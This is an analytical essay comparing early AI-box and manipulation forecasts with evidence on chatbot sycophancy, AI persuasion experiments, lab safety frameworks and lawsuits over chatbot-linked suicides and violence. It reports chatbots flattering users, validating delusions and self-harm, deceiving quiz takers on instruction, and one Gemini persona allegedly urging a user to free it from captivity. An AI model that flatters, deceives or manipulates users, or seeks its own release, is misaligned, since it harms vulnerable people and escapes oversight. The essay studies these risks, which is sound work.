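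In the logs, users also influenced the chatbot. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations went on for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages at a similar point. But a romantic message may be a sign that the user is already attached, so this doesn't prove that romance kept the user talking.

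Moore and colleagues' overall figure for sycophancy needs more caution. They put it at more than 70% of chatbot messages in one place and more than 80% in another. Both figures include messages that only summarise what the user said, which made up 36.3% of the total. Therapists do this deliberately, and ELIZA was programmed to do it. The team also excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions and had no comparison group of people who had talked to a chatbot for months without harm, so a high rate of flattery can't by itself explain why these users were harmed.

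The chatbots also sometimes supported thoughts of violence. The researchers confirmed by hand 82 messages in which users spoke of harming others. They report in one place that the chatbots encouraged such thoughts in a third of cases, and in another that the chatbots encouraged or facilitated violence in 17%. The 17% matches their rate for *discouraging* violence, so it may be an error. In the 69 messages where users mentioned suicide or self-harm, the chatbots discouraged it or pointed to outside help 56% of the time and encouraged or assisted it about 10% of the time. A habit of agreement could have produced the harmful replies, but the cause can't be determined from the logs.

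### Months of talk and two-hour games

Even the longest experiment was short compared with these logs, in which some users exchanged tens of thousands of messages within a few months. The average log has about 20,600 messages, or some 10,300 exchanges. At one minute per exchange, that would take around 170 hours, as long as 85 of Yudkowsky's two-hour games. A few very heavy users raise the average, and spirals can happen faster. Torres, who had no history of mental illness, came to believe within weeks that he was trapped in a false universe.

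A longer conversation would help the persuader in both the role-plays and the spirals, but in different ways. Someone playing the AI has to overcome a refusal, so he could use the extra time to try new arguments or wear the Gatekeeper down. A chatbot that only agrees has no refusal to overcome, so more time lets it endorse more of what the user says. Barnes had expected time to matter more than skill, though she was thinking of companions that would pass on their makers' opinions.

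This kind of agreement would be useless against a keeper who was resolved not to release the AI. If he typed that he would never release it, a purely sycophantic chatbot would praise his decision and strengthen his resolve. It could sway him only if he began to express doubts, which it would also endorse. A keeper who talked to it every day for months would have far more chances to express doubts than one who talked to it for two hours.

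## The means: deliberate argument

Yudkowsky and Bostrom expected an AI to choose its words for a purpose, since flattery alone would not move a gatekeeper who keeps refusing to release it. Researchers can test part of this prediction by telling a chatbot which conclusion to argue for. Although the researchers set the aim in these tests, the results show how well current systems argue when told to persuade.

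### Debate champions and canvassers

The largest comparison of AI with skilled humans is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, whose four studies covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three studies, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers measured each persuader's effect relative to a control group that had a neutral chat.

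The researchers told the AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to persuade by providing information. The human experts had several advantages. The debaters voted on which proposals everyone would argue for, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation. The best persuaders in each expert group won prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Who they were | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
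|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a fundraising firm, typically with about 10,000 career conversations each | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Selected laypeople | The best 87 of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 competitors, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

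The AI's own effect was about 13 points. In the first two studies, none of the 275 human persuaders had a higher estimated effect than the AI. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders.

Forty-three debaters then returned for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their effect rose by only about one point, which could be chance. They still trailed the AI in the same study by 4.1 points.

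The fourth study measured behaviour. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control group, and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

### What the AI did better

The AI's average reply had 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it lost its lead over the coached debaters. It was apparently no better than they were at choosing what to say in 50 words, but chatbots aren't normally slowed down like this.

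At full speed the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when it was slowed down. Groups of persuaders that made more claims had larger effects, and the total number of claims predicted the effect better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were poor at spotting falsehoods. Whether they thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were wrong.

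Patience seems to have mattered less. A machine doesn't tire, but the human persuaders showed no sign of fatigue either. The slowed AI's conversations averaged 6.4 turns and the coached debaters' averaged 4.7, yet the AI and the debaters were equally persuasive.

Bostrom's account of social manipulation includes modelling the listener's psychology, and Kokotajlo thought programs would learn what works on each kind of person. The study did not compare tailored with untailored arguments, so it can't show how much tailoring adds. It does show that an AI can beat experts mainly by supplying information. The researchers suggest that a person who hears many arguments is more likely to meet one that suits him. If so, volume would partly substitute for tailoring. Human persuaders who relied on stories, the other person's values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

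### Arguing for the wrong answer

An AI trying to escape might have to argue for something false. Liu, Salvi and colleagues tested this kind of persuasion in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), using a quiz of ten two-choice questions. They paid quiz takers for correct answers. Some people took the quiz alone, while others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a person who earned money by persuading them. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer.

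| Who argued | Correct answers when arguing for the right answer | Correct answers when arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (quiz taken alone) | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

When Claude misled people, they therefore got about 15 fewer answers right in every hundred, roughly twice the drop caused by the human persuaders. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and that its advice might not help. But the result varied with the model. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 beat the earlier human persuaders only when it argued for wrong answers.

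Claude's advantage also shrank during the quiz. On the first question, people followed it about 13 percentage points more often than they followed human persuaders, but the lead fell by about one point with each further question. Nearly all the decline came from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. When people stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it, they followed its advice less often afterwards (60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%). When human persuaders failed in the same way, people trusted them about as much as before.

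Liu and colleagues suggest that people learned to discount Claude after catching it deceiving them. If so, deception may lose more of its effect over long contact than flattery does, because a chatbot that endorses someone's beliefs gives him fewer chances to notice that it is unreliable than one that argues against what he knows. The quiz lasted only ten questions, though, and a more careful deceiver might lie only when it mattered.

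The two experiments had different results on style. Liu and colleagues found that Claude used more words of complete certainty, such as "totally", and that this partly accounted for its success. In the larger study, the AI used fewer such words than the humans did but was still more persuasive.

### From a changed opinion to a broken resolution

These systems have achieved superhuman persuasion in short text conversations with strangers, as Altman had forecast. The studies didn't test friends, doctors or experienced negotiators, who might still do better. Beating human experts by five points also doesn't mean an AI could persuade a determined keeper to let it out of its box. Humans seldom manage that, so a system could be better at it than any human and still usually fail.

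We can't tell from an average effect of 13 points how many people would abandon a firm commitment, because the average would be the same if everyone moved 13 points or if about one person in eight moved all the way across the scale. The people who switched sides had only said in a survey that they opposed a policy, and they lost nothing by changing their minds. The donors gave away part of a pound they had just received, whereas the canvassing firm's real donors had given about £36 each. The quiz takers had more reason to resist, because every wrong answer reduced their pay, but they hadn't resolved in advance to refuse anything.

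In the first two studies, the AI's advantage over humans was larger among people who had started out less favourable to the proposal. This weakens the idea that people who disagree at the outset can't be persuaded. A keeper differs from these people because he expects to be persuaded and has already decided how to respond.

### Is there a ceiling?

Sceptics think there is a low limit to how persuasive anyone can be, because people hold on to existing attitudes and pay little attention to messages. On this view, a much more intelligent speaker would soon reach that limit. Ernest Davis made a similar objection to Bostrom, arguing that greater intelligence need not bring a matching gain in power.

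Several results in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* support the sceptics. World-class debaters, with preparation and money at stake, moved people only 3.6 points more than random online workers did. The persuasive effect also grew more slowly than the number of claims, and the researchers fitted it to the logarithm of that number. Tripling the claims, from about 12 to 37, went with a gain of 4.2 points. If that pattern continued, another 4.2 points would take about 114 claims in one conversation, and few people would read them all.

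Most of the effect also faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers asked participants in the first three studies for their views again. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers gave participants in the donation study a new bonus after about four and a half months, and the earlier conversation had no detectable influence on how much they donated. Outside a paid study, few people would spend 14 minutes listening to a stranger's case for a policy. For mass persuasion, how many people a message reaches may matter more than how persuasive it is.

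The usual reply is that small advantages matter at scale. Small shifts in opinion can decide close elections, and one system can talk to many voters at once. If the result of the donation study held over a million similar conversations, the AI would raise about £147,000 more than the canvassers. Persuasion that fades can also still matter if the person acts at once, as SoundLogic did when he released the AI.

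Scale helps Bostrom's AI, which can approach many strangers, more than Yudkowsky's, which has to persuade a single keeper. An AI with only a one-in-10,000 chance of recruiting any given stranger as an accomplice would have about a 63% chance of recruiting at least one if it tried 10,000 strangers and they decided independently. An AI with a single keeper gets no such benefit, so it has to rely on deep influence over that person, which these experiments hardly measured, or on repeated conversations, which the researchers list as future work.

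The evidence therefore suggests that adding more information to a short chat has diminishing returns. It doesn't establish a limit for other methods, or for a superintelligence that knows its listener well.

### What the laboratories chose to guard against

AI companies took deliberate persuasion seriously before these results existed. In its first Preparedness Framework, a 2023 policy for handling dangerous capabilities, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. It graded each risk from "low" to "critical".

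On 15 April 2025, the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* removed persuasion from the capabilities the company tracked. OpenAI would track only capabilities that met five criteria. The capability had to be measurable and have a plausible route to harm. The harm had to be severe, impossible with older tools, and either immediate or beyond remedy. "Severe" meant killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

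OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not fit these criteria, though it didn't go through them one by one. It argued that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, such as laws on labelling the origin of AI-made content. The accompanying announcement, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), listed the remaining safeguards: the company's rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including covert influence operations.

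OpenAI kept a small part of Bostrom's concern as a subject for research under the name "long-range autonomy". Its definition includes a model that manipulates people when necessary to carry out a long plan.

Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna, a researcher at RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the company's reasons "entirely unpersuasive". He thought OpenAI was considering only ordinary, reversible harms, and that the harms would not stay that way as models improved. His objection is strongest against the severity test, because an AI could cause severe harm by talking a single official into a disastrous act.

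Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, added harmful manipulation in September 2025 to the capabilities for which it sets a critical level, the point at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. A representative quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) said the company had developed new tests with human participants.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets the threshold at a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, reasonably resulting in severe harm. It calls this threshold exploratory and classifies it as misuse, which it defines as threat actors using a model to cause harm. That definition excludes a chatbot that harms users through flattery with no threat actor involved. The framework recommends only moderate protection against theft of such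 a highly persuasive model, partly because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself.

### Did the expectation of persuasion distract from sycophancy?

There is some evidence that it did. Both companies used their frameworks to look for dangerous capabilities, meaning things a model can do when someone pushes it to its limit, whereas sycophancy is a habit that shows up in ordinary use. A chatbot that agreed with everyone would do badly on a test of whether it could move people to a chosen position, and so would look safe. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework nine days before it began releasing the GPT-4o update that flattered users. Persuasion had been a tracked risk for most of that update's development, but the tracking didn't stop the release.

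Some people who worried about deliberate persuasion also warned about flattery, as Barnes did in 2021. When OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, it said it was still studying the "relational capabilities" of its models, including their effect on emotional wellbeing. The company also knew about sycophancy but released the GPT-4o update because of good results from users.

Commercial pressure therefore explains the failure better than a mistaken theory of persuasion does. The theory may have made the gap easier to leave open, because it led companies to aim their strictest checks at malicious users and catastrophic harm. Companies have since begun to look at habits as well. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance, an unhealthy dependence on the chatbot, to its standard safety tests for new models. In March, Google DeepMind (2026) described a study that measured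 a model's propensity to manipulate people as well as its success, and compared explicit with non-explicit steering.

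## The act: what people did after talking to chatbots

People in the persuasion experiments changed a rating or gave away a few pence, while most people in the crisis cases did something irreversible. Because no researcher controlled the conditions in the crisis cases, we have to ask of each one who first thought of the act, and whether the chatbot proposed it, endorsed it, helped with it or failed to interrupt it.

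A chatbot may also convince a user of something without suggesting any action. For example, a man who comes to believe that his mother is plotting against him may attack her even if no one suggests it.

The accounts of these cases differ in reliability. A criminal court hears both sides and makes findings. A complaint, the document that opens an American lawsuit, gives one side's version, and that side's lawyers choose which messages to quote. A judge who refuses to dismiss the suit has decided only that the claims could succeed if the alleged facts are true.

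| Person and chatbot | Act | Length of contact | Basis of the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaswant Singh Chail, 19; Replika | Went to Windsor Castle to kill the Queen, December 2021 | 23 days | Findings of a criminal court |
| A Belgian man in his thirties; a character on the app Chai | Suicide, 2023 | About six weeks | His widow's account to a newspaper |
| Sewell Setzer, 14; Character.AI | Suicide, February 2024 | About ten months | A suit that ended in a settlement |
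| Adam Raine, 16; ChatGPT | Suicide, April 2025 | About seven months | A pending suit |
| Allan Brooks, 47; ChatGPT | Warned officials of an imaginary danger, May 2025 | Three weeks | His transcript and a pending suit |
| Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56; ChatGPT | Killed his mother and himself, August 2025 | Months | A pending suit |
| Jonathan Gavalas, 36; Gemini | Armed trip to intercept a truck, then suicide, autumn 2025 | About two months | A pending suit |
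| Mathias Habib, 15; ChatGPT | Suicide, April 2026 | About three months of talk about philosophy | A suit from October 2026 |

### Acts the user had already thought of

Chail's case is the only one of these that a court has examined in full. On Christmas Day 2021, a police officer met Chail in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. Chail was wearing a metal mask and holding a loaded crossbow, and he said he was there to kill the Queen. He later pleaded guilty. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) gives the judge's conclusions from six days of psychiatric evidence.

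Chail had his plan long before he used the chatbot. He wanted to avenge the Amritsar massacre of 1919, and early in 2021 he applied for police and army posts partly to get close to the royal family. He bought the crossbow on 9 November, then joined the companion app Replika on 2 December and named his character Sarai. Three days later he told it he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him.

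Sarai's replies were inconsistent, and it is hard to see a single aim behind them. When Chail asked on 22 December whether he could go after his target sooner than planned, it reassured him. But when he said he would probably die, it answered that his purpose was to live. On Christmas Eve it told him it would never let him die, but also agreed that they would be united in death. Chail told police he had given himself up because he remembered the remark about living, and Hilliard accepted this. Sarai may have helped to send him to the castle and then helped to stop him.

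Two of the three psychiatrists had treated Chail and thought he had been psychotic. The third, whom the prosecution had instructed, did not, but still thought that the chatbot's supportive programming might have strengthened Chail's intentions. One of the others said that loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts would have made him particularly vulnerable to encouragement. Chail said that joining Sarai in the afterlife was quite a big motive.

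Chail's sentences totalled nine years in custody and a further five on licence, according to the legal blogger obiterj (2023). Hilliard found that Chail was psychotic by the time of the offence, and that the psychosis had become attached to an idea he already had. He also accepted that Chail was autistic and depressed. So even in the best-documented case, it is uncertain how much the chatbot contributed. It didn't supply the target or the weapon, but it may have made dying seem more attractive to a man who expected the guards to shoot him.

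The evidence about the Belgian man is much thinner. His widow told the newspaper *La Libre* that he had become desperately anxious about climate change and had turned to a chatbot called Eliza. By her account, he offered to sacrifice himself if the chatbot would look after the planet, and it did not talk him out of it. She believed he would still be alive without those conversations. She knew him far better than any outsider, but she couldn't know what he would have done without the chatbot, and his anxiety had begun before he used it.

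Sewell Setzer, a Florida schoolboy, talked mostly to a Character.AI character based on a figure from *Game of Thrones*. He brought up suicide himself. The character once told him not to hurt himself, but in their last exchange before he killed himself, it welcomed his talk of coming home to it. Neither mentioned death in that exchange. A program continuing a love story could have produced the reply without any representation of what he meant, even though it reads as an invitation to anyone who knows he then died. The harm is the same either way, but the case fits the early prediction only if the program intended his death.

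A therapist had diagnosed Setzer with anxiety and a mood disorder some months after he started using the app. It is unclear whether the app made him ill or he turned to it because he was already ill. His mother sued in October 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, and Tech Justice Law, which represented her, called it especially notable that Character.AI's two founders remained defendants. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so the case will not go before a jury.

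Edelson PC (2026), the law firm representing Adam Raine's parents, claims that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts over several months, discouraged him from confiding in his family and finally gave him specific instructions. OpenAI denies responsibility. In a court filing quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, it attributes his death at least partly to his "misuse" of ChatGPT. The company has also said that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used the chatbot, and that ChatGPT directed him to help more than 100 times.

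Both descriptions of the conversations could be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and undermine that advice in the next. Counting the recommendations won't show which kind of message affected him more. In both accounts, the idea was his own. The dispute is over whether ChatGPT made him more likely to act on it, and whether it made the act easier.

In Soelberg's case the belief may have come partly from the chatbot. He killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, at their home in Connecticut. Edelson PC, which also represents her estate, alleges that ChatGPT validated his paranoid delusions and built a conspiracy theory around his mother. Hindustan Times reports the lawyers' argument more strongly, as a claim that ChatGPT convinced him to commit the acts. In its own summary, the firm says that the chatbot confirmed his belief that she was a threat and contributed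 to the killing, but does not say that it suggested killing her. Soelberg had also been unstable for years, according to press reports after his death.

If the lawyers are right, a chatbot gave a paranoid man a reason to fear his mother and did not have to propose any action. That would be a serious failure that neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom described, since in their accounts the AI tries to bring about a specific act.

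### Help with a practical decision

Users can also come to harm without delusions, romance or despair. Wan Bowen, a former software engineer in Seattle with severe epilepsy, worried that her medication would affect her speech in job interviews. In January 2026 she asked ChatGPT about taking less of it. According to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*, her parents allege that the chatbot drew up a schedule for stopping the medication altogether and at times encouraged her not to tell her doctors. She died in February, and the medical examiner attributed her death to epilepsy.

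She decided on her own that she wanted to reduce the drug, and ChatGPT came up with the plan. She voiced concern about it at least 158 times, according to a New York Times count, and in some exchanges ChatGPT reassured her instead of urging her to see a doctor. OpenAI calls the case heartbreaking and says its newer models are better at recognising when someone may need urgent care.

Wan wasn't deluded or trying to harm herself, so her death differs from the crisis cases. It is closer to what Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom feared from an Oracle AI, that someone would act in good faith on a flawed answer. But the alleged reassurance also helped persuade her, since she continued despite repeated doubts.

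### Acts that began with the chatbot

The cases most relevant to the early claim are those in which the idea for the act came from the chatbot. The allegations about Jonathan Gavalas are the clearest example. He began using Google's Gemini in August 2025 for help with writing, shopping and travel. His family's lawyers say the conversations became something like a romance within days, according to CBS News' *Google faces first lawsuit alleging its AI chatbot encouraged a Florida man*.

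His family blames this change on the chatbot. They claim that once he started using Gemini's voice mode, it "adopted a persona that Jonathan had never requested or initiated" (Bloomberg Government, *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*). The persona allegedly described itself as a conscious superintelligence and as his wife, and told him he had to free it from captivity.

Gemini then allegedly sent Gavalas on missions, which The Indian Express' *Gavalas vs Gemini* describes with quotations from the complaint. On 29 September he drove more than 90 minutes to a storage site near Miami International Airport, carrying knives and tactical gear. Gemini had allegedly told him that a truck would arrive there with a humanoid robot, and that he should stage an accident to destroy the truck, the records and any witnesses. No truck came. He sent the chatbot a photo of a nearby car's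 number plate, and it replied that the people watching him had followed him home.

At one point he asked whether he and Gemini were in a very realistic role-play. Gemini allegedly treated the question as a symptom of dissociation, a feeling of detachment from reality. He died three days after the trip to the airport. His family says that by then Gemini had presented death as the way for the two of them to be together.

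Google says that Gemini told Gavalas it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times, and that the company designs the chatbot not to encourage violence or self-harm. The Miami Herald reports that his wife wanted a divorce, he faced a domestic violence charge and his mortgage was going unpaid. These troubles could explain why he was open to a romance with a chatbot, but not why he drove to a particular storage site to wait for a robot.

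If the quotations are representative, the chatbot did more than agree with a plan Gavalas already had. It chose the place, the target and the violence, and it overcame a doubt he had expressed. That is closer to Yudkowsky's prediction than anything in the other cases. But lawyers for Gavalas's father selected the quotations, and we would need the full log to know what Gavalas contributed. If he had asked for a thriller, or welcomed each twist, the missions would be partly his. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, users drew chatbots into romance as well as the other way round.

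If the chatbot was writing a thriller, that would also explain the missing truck. A system trying to obtain a robot's body would have gained nothing from an accomplice at a site where no robot was due. If the complaint is accurate, the story led Gavalas to a physical act, but it looks more like fiction that he took literally than a plan.

Allan Brooks, a recruiter near Toronto with no history of mental illness, also acted on his chatbot's suggestion. In May 2025 he asked ChatGPT about the number pi, and over three weeks and some 300 hours it convinced him that he had invented a new branch of mathematics. According to the New York Times, which analysed the whole transcript, ChatGPT told him that his theory could break the encryption that protects the internet and that he should warn people. He wrote to security experts and government agencies, and ChatGPT drafted messages for him.

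Brooks had asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT kept reassuring him. He recovered after describing his theory to Gemini, which hadn't taken part in the earlier conversation and told him the theory was almost certainly not real. His case is better evidence than the Gavalas complaint for the claim that a chatbot can propose an act the user had not considered, because reporters had the complete transcript, but the act was much milder. A man who believes he has found a flaw in the world's security would reasonably tell someone, so once Brooks accepted the belief, he needed little further persuasion to write the letters.

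The claim made by the family of Mathias Habib, a Lebanese schoolboy, falls between the two groups. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) says ChatGPT led him "unprompted" into conversations about life as suffering and death as freedom. LBCI's fuller account, *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), shows that he raised philosophy himself. He had started reading Marcus Aurelius in January 2026 and asked the chatbot whether Stoicism was a cult. His parents allege that it steered him towards nihilism over the next three months. On 30 March he asked it directly about ending his life, and he died 23 days later.

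What happened between those two questions determines whether the chatbot introduced the idea of death, though a boy who reads the Stoics will come across the subject anyway. His family says the police found no mental illness or conflict at home and identified the conversations as a contributing factor. The lack of another known cause is weak evidence that the conversations contributed, because parents and investigators seldom learn everything that was on a teenager's mind.

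### The lawsuits at the end of 2026

American courts have so far done little to settle these disputes. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to have 12 suits against OpenAI managed together, including those over Raine, Brooks and Soelberg's mother. OpenAI supported this and Raine's father opposed it (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The order halted most proceedings until a coordinating judge took over.

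The original request was based on eight of those cases, five of which concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, which published these figures in *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), warns readers that they come from a partisan document. In that document, the plaintiffs' lawyers argue that ChatGPT's memory, human manner and flattery fostered dependence in all eight users.

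Google asked a federal judge to dismiss the Gavalas case in May 2026. According to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026), Google argued that the family's complaints about Gemini's design are really about what the chatbot wrote. Product liability law developed for physical objects, and applying it to words raises free speech questions. If the judge accepts this argument, the case could end without any finding on whether the chatbot influenced Gavalas.

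Newer suits cover a wider range of harm. On 16 October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced the Habib case along with two others, brought on behalf of Mariah Hill and Garrett Works. Both claim that months of manipulation by ChatGPT left them with AI psychosis, the press label for delusions that arise or worsen during heavy chatbot use.

In November the parents of a 13-year-old girl sued Google, alleging that Gemini diagnosed her with severe disorders and helped her plan her suicide. She did not attempt suicide. Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* reports that she once asked the chatbot how to stop her "addiction" to talking to it. Google replied that its search engine had shown crisis hotlines for years and that it had built the same protection into its AI search features.

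Several suits concern attacks on other people. Relatives of those killed and wounded in a shooting at Florida State University in 2025 blame ChatGPT for helping the accused man or failing to recognise the danger. By 25 November 2026, OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss their amended claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). In another suit, a North Carolina man alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Prosecutors had already dropped the criminal case against her for lack of evidence, so it isn't clear that she did what he alleges.

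The families of people shot at Tumbler Ridge, in Canada, in February 2026 are suing OpenAI, mainly for not alerting the police about the attacker. They allege that its systems flagged the attacker's account for planning gun violence eight months before the attack, and that managers overruled staff who wanted to alert the police. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not alert them, and Sam Altman has apologised, but this doesn't show whether talking to ChatGPT made the attack more likely.

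No lawsuit over a death linked to a chatbot appears to have reached a verdict as of December 2026. The lawsuits are also a skewed sample of what chatbots do, because people who were talked out of suicide by a chatbot have no reason to sue.

### How many people?

Chandra and colleagues cite nearly 300 cases of delusional spirals and at least 14 deaths linked to them. These counts miss anyone who never came forward and can include people whose delusions had another cause, so we can't calculate a rate from them.

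OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that, in a given week, about 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations, 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The company warned that such rare conversations are hard to detect and measure.

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so even the lowest of these rates covers a great many people:

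800,000,000 × 0.0007 = 560,000

The 560,000 is an estimate of how many people showed possible signs in one week, and some of them would appear again the next week. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged just one user in 2,000, those errors would account for 400,000 of the 560,000.

In 2025, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes a widely read blog, asked his readers whether they or people close to them had experienced AI psychosis. From their answers, he estimated that between one person in 100,000 and one in 10,000 develops it each year, depending on how strictly one defines it. His readers are not typical of the public, and they had to judge for themselves what counted as AI psychosis.

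Hospital records avoid some of these problems. In a study from early 2026, Østergaard and his colleagues searched the notes of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients and found 38 whose chatbot use appeared to have had harmful consequences, most often worsened delusions. But doctors record chatbot use only if they ask or the patient mentions it, so the search probably missed cases. It also covered only people who were already psychiatric patients, so it can't show how often healthy users fall ill.

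### Why these figures don't show causation

Many of the 560,000 people would have been ill without ChatGPT. Population studies suggest that roughly 25 to 30 people per 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder each year. At that rate, at least 200,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would develop one each year even if it had no effect on anyone. Some would talk to it about their delusions because they talk to it about everything else, and their logs would contain the same alarming material.

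Alexander's strict estimate is about one twenty-fifth of this background rate, and his loose estimate is a little over a third of it. If the strict estimate is right, chatbots could affect thousands of people, but the effect would be very hard to distinguish from ordinary year-to-year variation in national statistics on psychosis.

People also decide how much to use a chatbot. Someone who is lonely, sleepless or becoming manic may talk to it all night, so heavy use could be an early symptom rather than a cause. It can also be both, if the illness leads to more conversation and the conversation then makes the illness worse. A chat log from the weeks before a breakdown will look much the same whichever came first.

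To tell these explanations apart, researchers need a comparison group. They could follow people with similar histories who used chatbots a lot, a little or not at all. But the heavy users might still differ from the others in ways nobody had recorded. A change to the chatbot itself offers a better test, because users don't choose its date. If flattery causes psychosis, first episodes among heavy ChatGPT users should have become less common after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a less sycophantic model. Checking this would require linking OpenAI's usage records to medical records, with the users' consent.

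None of this makes an effect unlikely. Experiments have shown that agreement raises people's confidence within minutes, and in the logs, chatbots endorsed delusions for weeks. It would be surprising if this never made an illness worse. The available evidence doesn't establish how often it does, or how often it makes someone ill who would otherwise have stayed well.

### A first episode of psychosis

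In 2025, Joseph Pierre and colleagues, psychiatrists in California, described in detail the case of a 26-year-old woman who had never been psychotic before. Her brother had died three years earlier. After going a long time without sleep, she began asking ChatGPT whether he had left behind a digital version of himself. The chatbot at first warned her that it could not replace him, but then encouraged her search and told her she wasn't crazy. She became convinced that she could communicate with him through ChatGPT, and had to go to hospital.

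Her doctors had several other explanations to consider. She had depression and anxiety, and she was taking a prescribed stimulant for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Stimulants and lack of sleep can each bring on psychosis by themselves. Her delusions cleared up with antipsychotic medication but returned three months later, after she had stopped taking it, gone back to the stimulant and continued to use chatbots heavily.

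Because these changes overlapped, no one can tell from her relapse which of them was responsible. But Pierre and colleagues had her chat logs, so they could see the order in which the ideas appeared. She first raised the possibility of reaching her brother, and ChatGPT then helped her believe it.

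## The beneficiary: did anyone act on the AI's behalf?

In the early scenarios, people release the AI or work for it. The deaths and breakdowns in the crisis cases did not benefit the chatbots. But some users have campaigned to keep a model running, others have spread texts that chatbots wrote, and in July 2026 an AI system under test tried to get a stranger to help it with a task.

A program can benefit from what people do without having aims or persuading anyone, as wheat did when farmers spread it over much of the world. For each case, we therefore have to ask separately whether the program benefited and whether it steered people towards that result.

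### The campaigns to keep GPT-4o

When OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) describes how thousands of people posted petitions, testimonials and protests within hours. One student told Sam Altman that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users.

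In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) reports that in late September the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service could switch a conversation about a sensitive or emotional topic to another model, regardless of which model the user had chosen. Wu adds that protests continued under the hashtag #keep4o and peaked around 13 February 2026, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o after about two weeks' notice. Fortune reported that the model's supporters begged Altman to keep it alive, but this time the company did not give way.

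GPT-4o is still available through the API, the interface that lets other software use OpenAI's models, according to OpenAI's help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. But Wu notes that four days after the retirement, OpenAI removed the API version that matched the one in ChatGPT, leaving only older versions. In May 2026 the #Keep4o Community (2026) was still asking OpenAI to restore access for paying users or sell it as an add-on.

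The campaign kept GPT-4o available for about six more months and influenced later models. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers preferred its warmth and needed more time to move their work, such as developing creative ideas, to another model. Their feedback also shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI tried to give some of the qualities people had missed. Users can now adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounds.

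### What the campaigners wanted

Few campaigners argued for the model's own sake. Lai studied 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts during the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. Lai thinks the loss of choice turned private complaints into a protest about rights, but the posts can show only that complaints about lost choice and about rights tended to occur together.

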